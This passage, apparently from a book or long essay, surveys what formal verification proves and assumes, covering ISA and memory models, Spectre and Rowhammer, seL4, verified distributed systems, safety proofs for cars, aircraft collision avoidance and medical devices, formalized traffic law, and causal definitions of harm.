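Tests with random sequences of instructions revealed a mistake in an instruction that reports security permissions. Reid also traced how secret data could move through the microcontroller specification and found possible attacks that the architects had not considered, which meant they needed to change the intended design even though the specification described it correctly.

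### Sail models of Arm and RISC-V

In *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (2019), Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues automatically translated Arm's text into Sail, a language for describing instruction set architectures (ISAs). Software can turn a Sail description into a program that imitates the processor or into definitions for proof assistants. The group also wrote a Sail description of RISC-V, an open and much simpler ISA, by hand. It took about 5,000 lines, compared with 23,000 for the public Arm version.

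The Sail code for a RISC-V instruction that loads a value from memory works as follows:

1. Add a fixed offset to the number in a register to get a virtual address.
2. Check that the address is suitably aligned, and signal an error if it is not.
3. Translate it into a physical address, and signal an error if the translation fails.
4. Read one, two, four or eight bytes and put the result in the chosen register.

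The group ran 15,400 of Arm's tests on the more complete, non-public Arm model. Only 24 tests that had passed on Arm's own version failed on this model, and those failures point to faults in the translation. The RISC-V model passed all 181 tests in the main parts of a public test suite. Both models could start Linux, although newer versions ran into a problem on the Arm model that the group had not yet diagnosed.

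The group then used Isabelle to prove that a simpler description of Arm's address translation was correct under stated conditions. In doing so, they found that Arm's original text omitted a byte-order reversal and, in several places, might use a variable before giving it a value. Arm confirmed these errors, which it had not caught in its extensive testing.

Engineers can also check a circuit design against a Sail description. In 2025 Louis-Emile Ploix and colleagues published a proof that the design of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small RISC-V processor with extra memory protection, always exchanges the same sequence of reads and writes with memory as its Sail description. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* explains that the proof covers all possible executions, whereas the more common kind explores only a limited number of steps. The developers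 adapted the proof to the ordinary Ibex, the main processor core in the OpenTitan security chip, and still advise combining proof with conventional testing. The proof doesn't rule out manufacturing faults, because it covers only the circuit design.

### Two processors that both read 0

The models so far each describe a single processor. When several processors share memory, even a four-line program can give a surprising result. Let x and y be memory locations that both contain 0.

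| Processor 0 | Processor 1 |
|---|---|
| Write 1 to x | Write 1 to y |
| Read y | Read x |

Suppose memory handles these operations one after another, with each processor's operations in the order shown. If processor 0 reads 0 from y, that read came before processor 1's write to y. The order must then be write x, read y, write y, read x. So processor 1 reads 1 from x, and the two processors cannot both read 0.

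On real x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, they can. Writing to memory is slow, so a processor puts each write in a private queue, called a store buffer, and carries on:

1. Processor 0 puts "x = 1" in its buffer.
2. Processor 1 puts "y = 1" in its buffer.
3. Processor 0 reads y from memory and gets 0.
4. Processor 1 reads x from memory and gets 0.
5. Both buffers pass their writes to memory.

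Programmers can prevent this by placing an MFENCE instruction between the write and the read on each processor. The instruction makes the processor empty its buffer before continuing.

A memory model specifies which results a program can produce. Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues first tried to write one by formalizing Intel's and AMD's manuals, as they describe in *x86-TSO*. The manuals relied on an undefined notion of "causality", and *A Better x86 Memory Model*, by Owens, Sarkar and Sewell, reports that the resulting model was unsound, meaning that it ruled out results that real chips produce. Paul Loewenstein had found a short program that produced one of these results on an Intel Core 2 Duo.

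The group therefore built a model, x86-TSO, from the examples in the manuals, experiments on chips, and what they knew of the manufacturers' intentions and programmers' needs. In the model, each processor has one store buffer, which releases writes in order, and all processors share a single memory. The table compares x86-TSO with Intel's documents on three test programs.

| Result | Intel, 2007 | Intel, 2008–2010 | Seen on chips | x86-TSO |
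|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two processors see two others' writes in opposite orders | Allowed | Forbidden | No | Forbidden |
| Loewenstein's result | Forbidden | Allowed | Yes | Allowed |
| Two processors write to one location, and each then reads the other's value | Forbidden | Allowed, probably by accident | No | Forbidden |

Experiments can show that a result is possible but not that it is impossible. One result that x86-TSO allows appeared only 4 times in 3.2 billion runs, and only on one machine. Sewell and colleagues acknowledged that some existing or future chip might not fit the model.

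Programmers can still use the model to settle practical questions. In 1999 Linux developers exchanged 119 messages about whether a program could release a lock on shared data with an ordinary write, which is faster than a locked instruction. They seem to have reached an answer only with help from Intel staff. In x86-TSO the ordinary write is safe because the buffer sends writes to memory in order, so any changes to the shared data arrive before the write that releases the lock.

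### Time, caches and electrical disturbance

An ISA defines what an instruction computes but usually not how long it takes. The time depends partly on caches, small fast memories that keep recently used data. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that use such differences in time to read secrets. Consider a program with two tables, A and B:

if i < n then read B[A[i]]

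A has n entries, and the condition is meant to stop the program from reading beyond them. A fast processor may predict that the condition is true and start the next step before it has evaluated it. If i is too large, A[i] may be a secret stored elsewhere in memory, and the processor fetches an entry of B whose position depends on that secret. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results, as the ISA requires. But the entry of B stays in the cache, and an attacker who measures which entries load quickly can work out the secret.

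In one form of Spectre, the processor guesses that a bounds check will pass and briefly reads past the end of an array. Meltdown exploited processors that let a program briefly compute with the operating system's private data before a permission check took effect. In both cases the registers and memory end up exactly as the instruction set architecture (ISA) requires, but the discarded work can change how long later memory accesses take. A proof that a program never uses an entry beyond the end of an array is still correct at the level of the ISA, but it does not cover what someone can learn by measuring those times.

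Rowhammer causes a different kind of failure. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tightly packed rows, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in the next, changing data there although no program has written to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Proofs about the ISA remain valid, but they assume that memory keeps what programs store there. When that assumption fails, even the values in registers can be wrong.

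Manufacturers have added defences, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google still caused errors in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules they tested from one large manufacturer. Omohundro has suggested a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics, which engineers could use to identify every dangerous access pattern and keep software from producing it. Engineers would still need to take measurements from each manufacturer's chips to show that the model fits them.

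### Contracts that include leakage

Computer scientists have responded to Spectre by adding leakage to the specification. In *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021), Marco Guarnieri and colleagues define a contract that lists what a program may reveal as it runs, such as the addresses it reads. Let C(p, s) be the list for program p started in state s, and let H(p, s) be what an attacker can observe on the actual hardware, such as the contents of the cache. The hardware satisfies the contract if

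∀p, s, s′. C(p, s) = C(p, s′) → H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

In words, if two starting states are indistinguishable under the contract, the attacker cannot tell them apart either. Programmers then have to prove that C(p, s) does not depend on any secret. Together, the two results imply that the attacker learns nothing about any secret from H.

In the Spectre example, suppose the contract lists only the addresses that the program reads according to the ISA. When i is too large, the program reads nothing from either table, so the list is the same for every secret. But the contents of the cache still depend on the secret, so the processor violates the contract. A more permissive contract also lists the addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. The processor may satisfy this contract, but the programmer then has to prevent leaks after wrong guesses too, for instance by making the processor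 wait until it has checked the condition.

Zilong Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the designs of several open-source RISC-V processors satisfy contracts of this kind. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial chips because the designs are secret, but they can test the chips. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), Oleksenko and colleagues generated programs and inputs whose runs an attacker should not be able to tell apart, then tested this on six x86 processors. They found four previously unknown leaks between parts of a system that the processor should keep separate.

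A contract protects only against leaks covered by its model of what an attacker can observe. In 2022, researchers used an attack called Hertzbleed to show that some x86 processors adjust their speed according to power use, which depends on the data being processed. Code that always executes the same steps can therefore take different amounts of time for different secrets. If that model covers only the cache, a proof that the contract holds does not rule out this leak.

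### What seL4 assumes about hardware

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs assume. It includes the following:

- The processor works as specified, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its permitted operating conditions.
- The kernel's assembly code is correct, including the parts that manage caches and address translation.
- Devices do not write directly to memory in ways the kernel cannot control.
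- For the proof about keeping information secret, attackers do not use timing.

Rowhammer violates the assumption that the hardware works as specified, while Meltdown relies on timing. The seL4 theorems had never covered Meltdown, and in 2018 the developers protected against it by adding an option for x86 processors that hides most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs.

Researchers have since narrowed some assumptions. The original proof covered the kernel's C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. A later proof connected most of the compiled code to a formal model of the Arm ISA, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that it omits certain functions that control the hardware directly. In 2018 Hira Syeda and Gerwin Klein formalized the hardware that translates addresses, including the cache that stores recent translations. Their model allows proofs about some operations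 that earlier work had to assume were correct.

From 2012, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested the approach on vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At first, a red team of professional hackers could take it over fairly easily. Engineers then moved important software onto seL4, which kept the parts separate, and rebuilt other components with tools that rule out common programming errors. In 2015 the red team had six weeks and control of one part of the onboard system, but could not break out of that part or disturb the flight controls.

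The hackers started inside the system, which made this a demanding test of the separation that seL4 is supposed to provide. But only one team tried, with limited time, and the engineers had changed so much at once that we cannot credit the result to the kernel's proof alone. None of these proofs would stop somebody from jamming a helicopter's radio.

### Bugs around verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for where such assumptions fail in distributed systems, which run on several computers that exchange messages and have to keep their data consistent. They spent more than eight months examining three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

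| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

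One of Chapar's bugs led to a reply without a question. Chapar promised that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause, but the following could happen:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a certain name, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name.
3. The network delivers A's original message again to a third server, which puts "NA" back.
4. Client C, using that server, reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be.

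Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The proof was valid, but its assumption about the network, part of W in the scheme W, S ⊢ R, was false.

The group looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems, and found none in the verified protocols. The proofs therefore did prevent the errors they covered. The faulty linking code and specifications were typically only a few hundred lines long, which makes testing them practical. The group built tools that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The study covered only three systems, all research prototypes, so the proportions may not apply to commercial software.

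Similar problems still turn up. In February 2026 the developer of libcrux, a verified cryptography library, stated that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic in an open dispute with the developer, responded by reporting three. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and one was in a proof documented as complete.

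SP1 Hypercube is software that imitates a RISC-V processor and produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025 its developer announced a project to use Lean to verify all of its core "chips", which are software components. Cody Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) examines what the project achieved and a bug in the software. The proofs established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

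## Proved safety rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices

A proof about a processor can go through its state changes one at a time, but a car keeps moving between its software's decisions. Engineers model such machines as hybrid systems, which combine step-by-step program decisions with continuous physical motion. The equations of motion are usually simple and well tested. Deciding what to assume about other drivers, pilots and patients is harder.

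### How a proof covers continuous motion

A safety proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every program step and every stretch of motion. The proof needs one because it can't check every instant of a journey separately. In the program for the largest number, the claim about the current best was an invariant.

Suppose a car approaches a stop line at speed v, the line is a distance d ahead, and the car can brake at b metres per second per second (m/s²). The invariant is

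v² ≤ 2bd

While the car brakes, v falls at the rate b and d falls at the rate v. Both sides of the condition therefore fall at the rate 2bv, so if it holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops. Since v² is never negative, d cannot become negative, and the car never crosses the line.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 80 metres from the line, and brakes at b = 6 m/s². The two sides of the inequality v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the line, are 900 and 960. After a second of braking, the speed is 24 m/s, the line is 53 metres away, and the two sides are 576 and 636. The difference is still 60, so the car stops 5 metres short of the line.

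The software also has to decide when to brake. Suppose it decides once a second and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s². It may let the car accelerate only if the invariant will still hold a second later. If the line is 120 metres away, the car would then be travelling at 32 m/s with 89 metres left. The square of its speed, 1,024, would be below the limit of 1,068, so it may accelerate. If the line is only 80 metres away, it has to brake. Both choices preserve the invariant, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

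KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are proof assistants for hybrid systems. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists proofs about car controllers, aircraft manoeuvres and the European Train Control System. It also explains that a proof based on an invariant does not require solving the equations of motion, but someone still has to find the invariant. KeYmaera can search for one, though the search may fail in practice, according to *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014).

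### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets out rules meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. The rules cannot prevent every accident, because other drivers make mistakes and a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway cannot stop every other car from hitting it. Called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they are one interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care.

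The first rule is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. Write v and u for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, a for the greatest acceleration during it, b for the rear car's minimum braking and B for the front car's maximum braking. The safe distance is

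d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the result for two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of at most 2 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s².

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 31 | 31 |
| Rear car, while braking | 128 | 85.3 |
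| Front car, while braking | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Safe distance | 102.8 | 60.1 |

The formula compares only where the cars stop, so the proof has to rule out a collision before then. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

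A situation is dangerous when the gap between the cars is smaller than the safe distance d. The rear car must then respond within ρ seconds and brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Every dangerous episode starts from a safe distance and ends without a collision, and no collision can happen outside such an episode, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes RSS for motion along the road in KeYmaera X and proves that no collisions occur.

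### Choosing the numbers and measuring the speeds

The same proof supports a following distance of 103 metres or 60 metres, depending on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. Each braking rate is an assumption about the real world. If the rear car stays 60 metres behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car hits it at about 42 km/h in the worst case.

If the formula set no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it would treat every car ahead as standing still, and the 60 metres would become 116. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for wet or icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the difference between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. "Reasonable care" has open texture,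 and a manufacturer's choice of numbers does not settle what it means for a court.

The software gets the speeds from the car's sensors. If they report 30 m/s for a front car travelling at 25 m/s, the software keeps a distance of 60 metres instead of the required 77.

For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on statistics. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Showing this by road tests alone would take about 30 billion miles, and the tests would have to start again after every software change. They propose that at least two independent subsystems detect each object. If each failed once in about 30,000 hours, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure the individual rates with a manageable amount of recorded driving, but they would still be assuming that the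 failures are unrelated. Heavy rain, for example, might affect both subsystems at once.

### Advice that keeps aircraft apart

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, to replace TCAS. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, but it never tells them to turn. It chooses its advice using a huge table of scores, which a computer calculated by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

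Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team. The property they wanted was that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The table was too large to verify directly, so they proceeded as follows:

1. For each piece of advice, they defined a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice keeps the aircraft apart.
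2. They used KeYmaera to prove that the regions are safe under a model of how aircraft move.
3. They compared the advice in the table with the safe regions.

In the model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. The pilot starts to follow the advice within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, and the sensors are assumed to be perfect. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by saying that most planes fly straight most of the time.

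In a simple case, two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height. The system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the pilot reacts at once. The aircraft reaches that rate after about 3 seconds. From then on, its total climb t seconds after the advice is 25t − 39 feet, so it passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, the advice is safe only if they start nearly 5,000 feet apart.

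The theorem resembles the one about the stop line. If the aircraft start in a safe region, and the system only issues advice when they are inside that advice's safe region, they never come too close, however often the advice changes. Jeannin and colleagues wrote each region in two equivalent ways, one that made the proof easier and one that a computer could quickly compare with the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the theorem as a test case for transferring a proof from one version to the other.

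The comparison covered 648.6 billion points in the table. Assuming a 3-second pilot delay, it found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), where the table's advice was outside its safe region but some other advice would have been safe. The other 97.7% includes situations in which the aircraft are already too close for any advice to be provably safe, so it is not a safety rate.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would pass through the same height after 12 seconds, still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally, and the danger would be over. But the table advises "do not climb". A pilot who responds by levelling off stays in the other aircraft's path, and about 20 seconds later the two pass within 67 feet of each other vertically.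 The designers traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them.

Many of the counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for such changes in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the delay and acceleration assumed for the pilot. They call the comparison a thorough test and not a verification, because in flight the system also interpolates between the points they checked. The development team had independently found one of the faults, another ill-timed "do not climb", by simulation.

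Later work relaxed the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within fixed limits, and proves when the first pilot has a winning strategy. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The proofs also assume that pilots follow the system's advice, so they would not cover a crew that obeyed a conflicting instruction from an air traffic controller. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions.

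### What a proof assumes about a patient

A pacemaker senses heartbeats and sends an electrical pulse when one is late. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled a common type that monitors and stimulates both an upper chamber (atrium) and a lower one (ventricle). They based the model on descriptions from the manufacturer Boston Scientific.

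Their model of the patient contains almost no physiology. Each chamber may beat at any time between a minimum and a maximum interval after its last beat. If the minimum is zero and there is no maximum, the model covers every sequence of beats the device could encounter, healthy or not. A model checker then showed that the basic pacemaker has two properties:

- No more than 1,000 milliseconds pass between one ventricular beat and the next, which keeps the rate at 60 a minute or above.
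- The pacemaker never stimulates the ventricle less than 400 milliseconds after its last beat, so it never drives it faster than 150 a minute.

They next added mode switching. In some patients the atria race while the ventricles beat normally, and a pacemaker that matches every atrial beat would make the ventricles race too. Mode switching detects this and temporarily stops the pacemaker from following the atria. With it, the second property still held but the first failed. When the device returned to normal, it started timing the next pulse from an atrial beat, which could delay the pulse by up to 150 milliseconds and briefly lower the rate to about 52 beats a minute. Each function makes sense separately, and testers could easily miss the fault because it appears only at the moment of switching.

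The first property counts every pacemaker pulse as a beat. If a wire breaks or the heart muscle fails to respond, the pacemaker can satisfy the property even though the heart does not beat. The loose model of the patient also includes hearts that race by themselves, so it cannot be used to prove that the ventricles never race. To study racing that the pacemaker causes, Jiang and colleagues had to narrow the model to ventricles that beat every 500 to 800 milliseconds. The PRECISE Center, a research group at the same university, says yes-or-no requirements are not enough for the variety of real patients.

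*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety theorem for insulin pumps. It models a patient with type 1 diabetes using three equations, for blood glucose, blood insulin and the delayed effect of the insulin. The patient's characteristics may vary within known ranges, and meals may come without warning as long as they add glucose no faster than a fixed limit. The theorem guarantees that glucose stays in a chosen range if certain inequalities hold. One requires enough insulin action to counter the largest meal. Others require the body to clear insulin quickly enough, because a pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered.

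In this model, outside disturbances can only add glucose. Exercise often lowers it, so a patient who goes for a run may leave the range that the theorem covers. The controller must also estimate insulin levels that no sensor measures, and the proof requires a limit that the estimation error never exceeds. Singh and colleagues set that limit at three standard deviations, calculated by a statistical filter. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in 370 exceeds it.

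The controller was also tested in simulations with a 13-variable model of the patient, but the theorem applies only to the three equations. According to *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a 13-variable simulator as a platform for computer testing in 2008.

### German traffic rules in temporal logic

Engineers defined the properties used in proofs about following distance or near collisions, but a self-driving car must also obey traffic law, which lawmakers wrote for people. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has translated parts of that law into temporal logic. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues began with the rules for German motorways, drawing on the road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road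 Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in precise prose, which lawyers could check, before writing it as a formula.

Their rule on following distance, with e for the self-driving car and o for any other car, is

□( samelane(e, o) ∧ ahead(o, e) ∧ ¬O₃(cutin(o, e) ∧ P ¬cutin(o, e)) → safedistance(e, o) )

O₃ means "at some time in the last 3 seconds" and P means "a moment earlier". The part inside O₃ is true when o has just begun to cut in. The car must always keep a safe distance from any car ahead in its lane, unless that car began to cut in less than about 3 seconds ago.

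The distance formula resembles the one in RSS, but the assumed values are very different. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, with braking of 10 m/s² for the self-driving car and 10.5 m/s² for other vehicles. For two cars at 30 m/s, the safe distance is then about 11 metres, compared with the 60 or 103 metres calculated earlier. The short reaction time is suitable for a computer, but the braking figures leave little margin on a wet road.

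Several other everyday expressions needed thresholds as well.

| Expression | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Braking "abruptly", with no car ahead | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| "Only slightly higher speed" than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| "Congestion" | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| "Slow-moving traffic" | The same at 30 km/h or less |
| Impeding the "traffic flow" | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could properly drive |

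German law forbids drivers from braking sharply without a good reason. The prose version of the formal rule classifies braking as unnecessary if it exceeds a threshold, unless the car is already too close to the vehicle in front. If there is a vehicle ahead, the threshold applies to the difference between the two cars' braking. Read literally, the rule classifies braking hard for a deer on an otherwise empty road as unnecessary, though a court would presumably accept the deer as a good reason.

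The printed formula for this rule also contains a mistake. It defines unnecessary braking as "if the car is slowing, then …" when the definition should be "the car is slowing, and …". An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so every car that is not slowing counts as braking unnecessarily. The prose version is correct, and the group's software cannot have used the printed definition, because the results would then have shown nearly every recorded car breaking the rule.

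Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the approach to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They again had to make ambiguous rules more concrete before formalizing them. Formulas that cover every situation become large, which is a problem for a car that has to plan its path quickly. *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, by Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff, simplifies the formulas for the car's current situation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys work that includes a 2024 system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic.

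### How often drivers break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their motorway rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limit | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules they tested | 36.6% |

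More than a third of the vehicles broke the distance rule, even though the rule assumes faster reactions than any human driver has. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) measured the share of time rather than the share of vehicles, and found that drivers in German recordings lacked a safe distance about 8% of the time. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The two studies' results are compatible, since many drivers may each be too close for a short time.

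Violation rates like these also help to check whether a formalization is faithful to the law. The 2020 paper notes that a rate close to 100% would probably indicate an error in the formalization, and this check would have caught the error in the braking formula. A rate of 37% is harder to interpret, because the threshold may be wrong or many people may drive too close. The count depends on choices that the law leaves open, as it did for the programs that issued anything from no speeding tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

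The results also matter for RSS. Its developers point out that there would be no accidents if all road users followed the rules and kept to the assumptions, but real drivers do not behave like that. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) likewise found frequent violations of distance and speed rules, and concluded that self-driving cars need to know how people actually drive.

### Responsibility and monitoring

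All these guarantees are conditional. An RSS car will not hit the car in front if its sensors are accurate, its brakes work as assumed and the driver in front brakes no harder than the assumed maximum. Critics of formal guarantees point out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it cannot crash, and defenders answer that nobody could honestly offer one. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) says that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible.

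A conditional guarantee can still help assign responsibility. After a crash, investigators can compare the recorded speeds and distances with the formula. If the rear car kept its distance and responded in time, but the front car braked at 10 m/s² when the limit was 8, the rear car did what the rule required. Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas self-driving cars record what happens around them. Comparing the record with the formula works best when the assumptions concern other people's conduct. If the road was icier than the braking figure allowed for, no other driver broke a rule, and someone has to take responsibility for the choice of figure.

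The conditions are also precise enough for software to check while the machine is running. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking ACAS X's advice against the safe regions during flight and replacing any advice that falls outside them. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from the formal model of RSS and uses them to measure how well simulated driving agrees with the model.

A monitor helps more the earlier it can raise the alarm. A car that detects a wet road can increase its following distance long before anyone brakes. If the front car brakes too hard, the rear car has only seconds to react, although in the earlier example it would just avoid the collision by braking at 7 m/s² instead of 6, if its tyres had enough grip. Gressenbuch and Althoff have tried to predict traffic rule violations, which is difficult because critical situations are rare and recordings contain few of them.

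A monitor can only check what the machine can measure. A car can measure the gap to the car in front fairly directly, but an insulin pump's controller receives glucose readings and has to infer the rest, including how the patient responds to insulin. If that response drifts outside the assumed range, the first sign may be a glucose level that is already too high or too low.

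## Attempts to define harm formally

Proofs about cars and pacemakers concern particular bad events, such as a collision or a gap of more than a second between heartbeats, which engineers chose in advance. A more ambitious specification would use the medical maxim "first, do no harm":

∀a. performs(a) → ¬harms(a)

This is only as good as the definition of "harms". People can write a definition and test it against cases even if, as Young argued, none can be complete. There is also practical demand for one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that stakeholders told the European Commission the word needed defining.

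### A causal model of a medical decision

Whether an action harms someone depends on what it causes, so formal definitions of harm usually start from a causal model. The model has variables, equations that calculate some variables from others, and probabilities for background facts that the equations do not explain. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

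Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The model includes three background facts about each patient, which are independent of one another:

- 50% are robust and survive the disease without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, so it does nothing for them.
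- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

A patient's survival then follows from one of three equations:

No treatment: survives = robust

Treatment 1: survives = robust ∨ ¬resistant

Treatment 2: survives = ¬allergic

Under Treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of patients, so both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, and a clinical trial would find no difference between them.

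We can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a robust, allergic patient dies after treatment 2. If we keep the background facts and change the treatment to "none", the first equation shows that the patient would have lived.

### Harm compared with a baseline action

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing the action taken, a, with a default action, ā. Let y be the actual outcome and U the utility, a number for how good things are for the person affected. Leaving out background details such as medical history, the harm is

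h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. Outcomes that would have been no better count as zero. The definition of benefit swaps the two utilities.

If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment, then the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment but would have lived without it.

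| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |
| Killed by the treatment but would have lived without it | 0% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

Treatment 2 saves more people but kills some who would have lived, and the two effects cancel in the average. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. They propose choosing the action with the highest expected utility minus λ times the expected harm. Any positive λ favours treatment 1, which they say doctors also prefer.

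"Counterfactual Harm" applies its method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data. A dose slightly below the one with the best average result reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility d instead of a default action. Suppose x happened and led to outcome o. Then x harmed a person if there is some alternative x′ for which

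- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ended up below the default level; and
- H2: x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′ that is better for the person.

For "strict" harm they add a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would actually have happened under x′.

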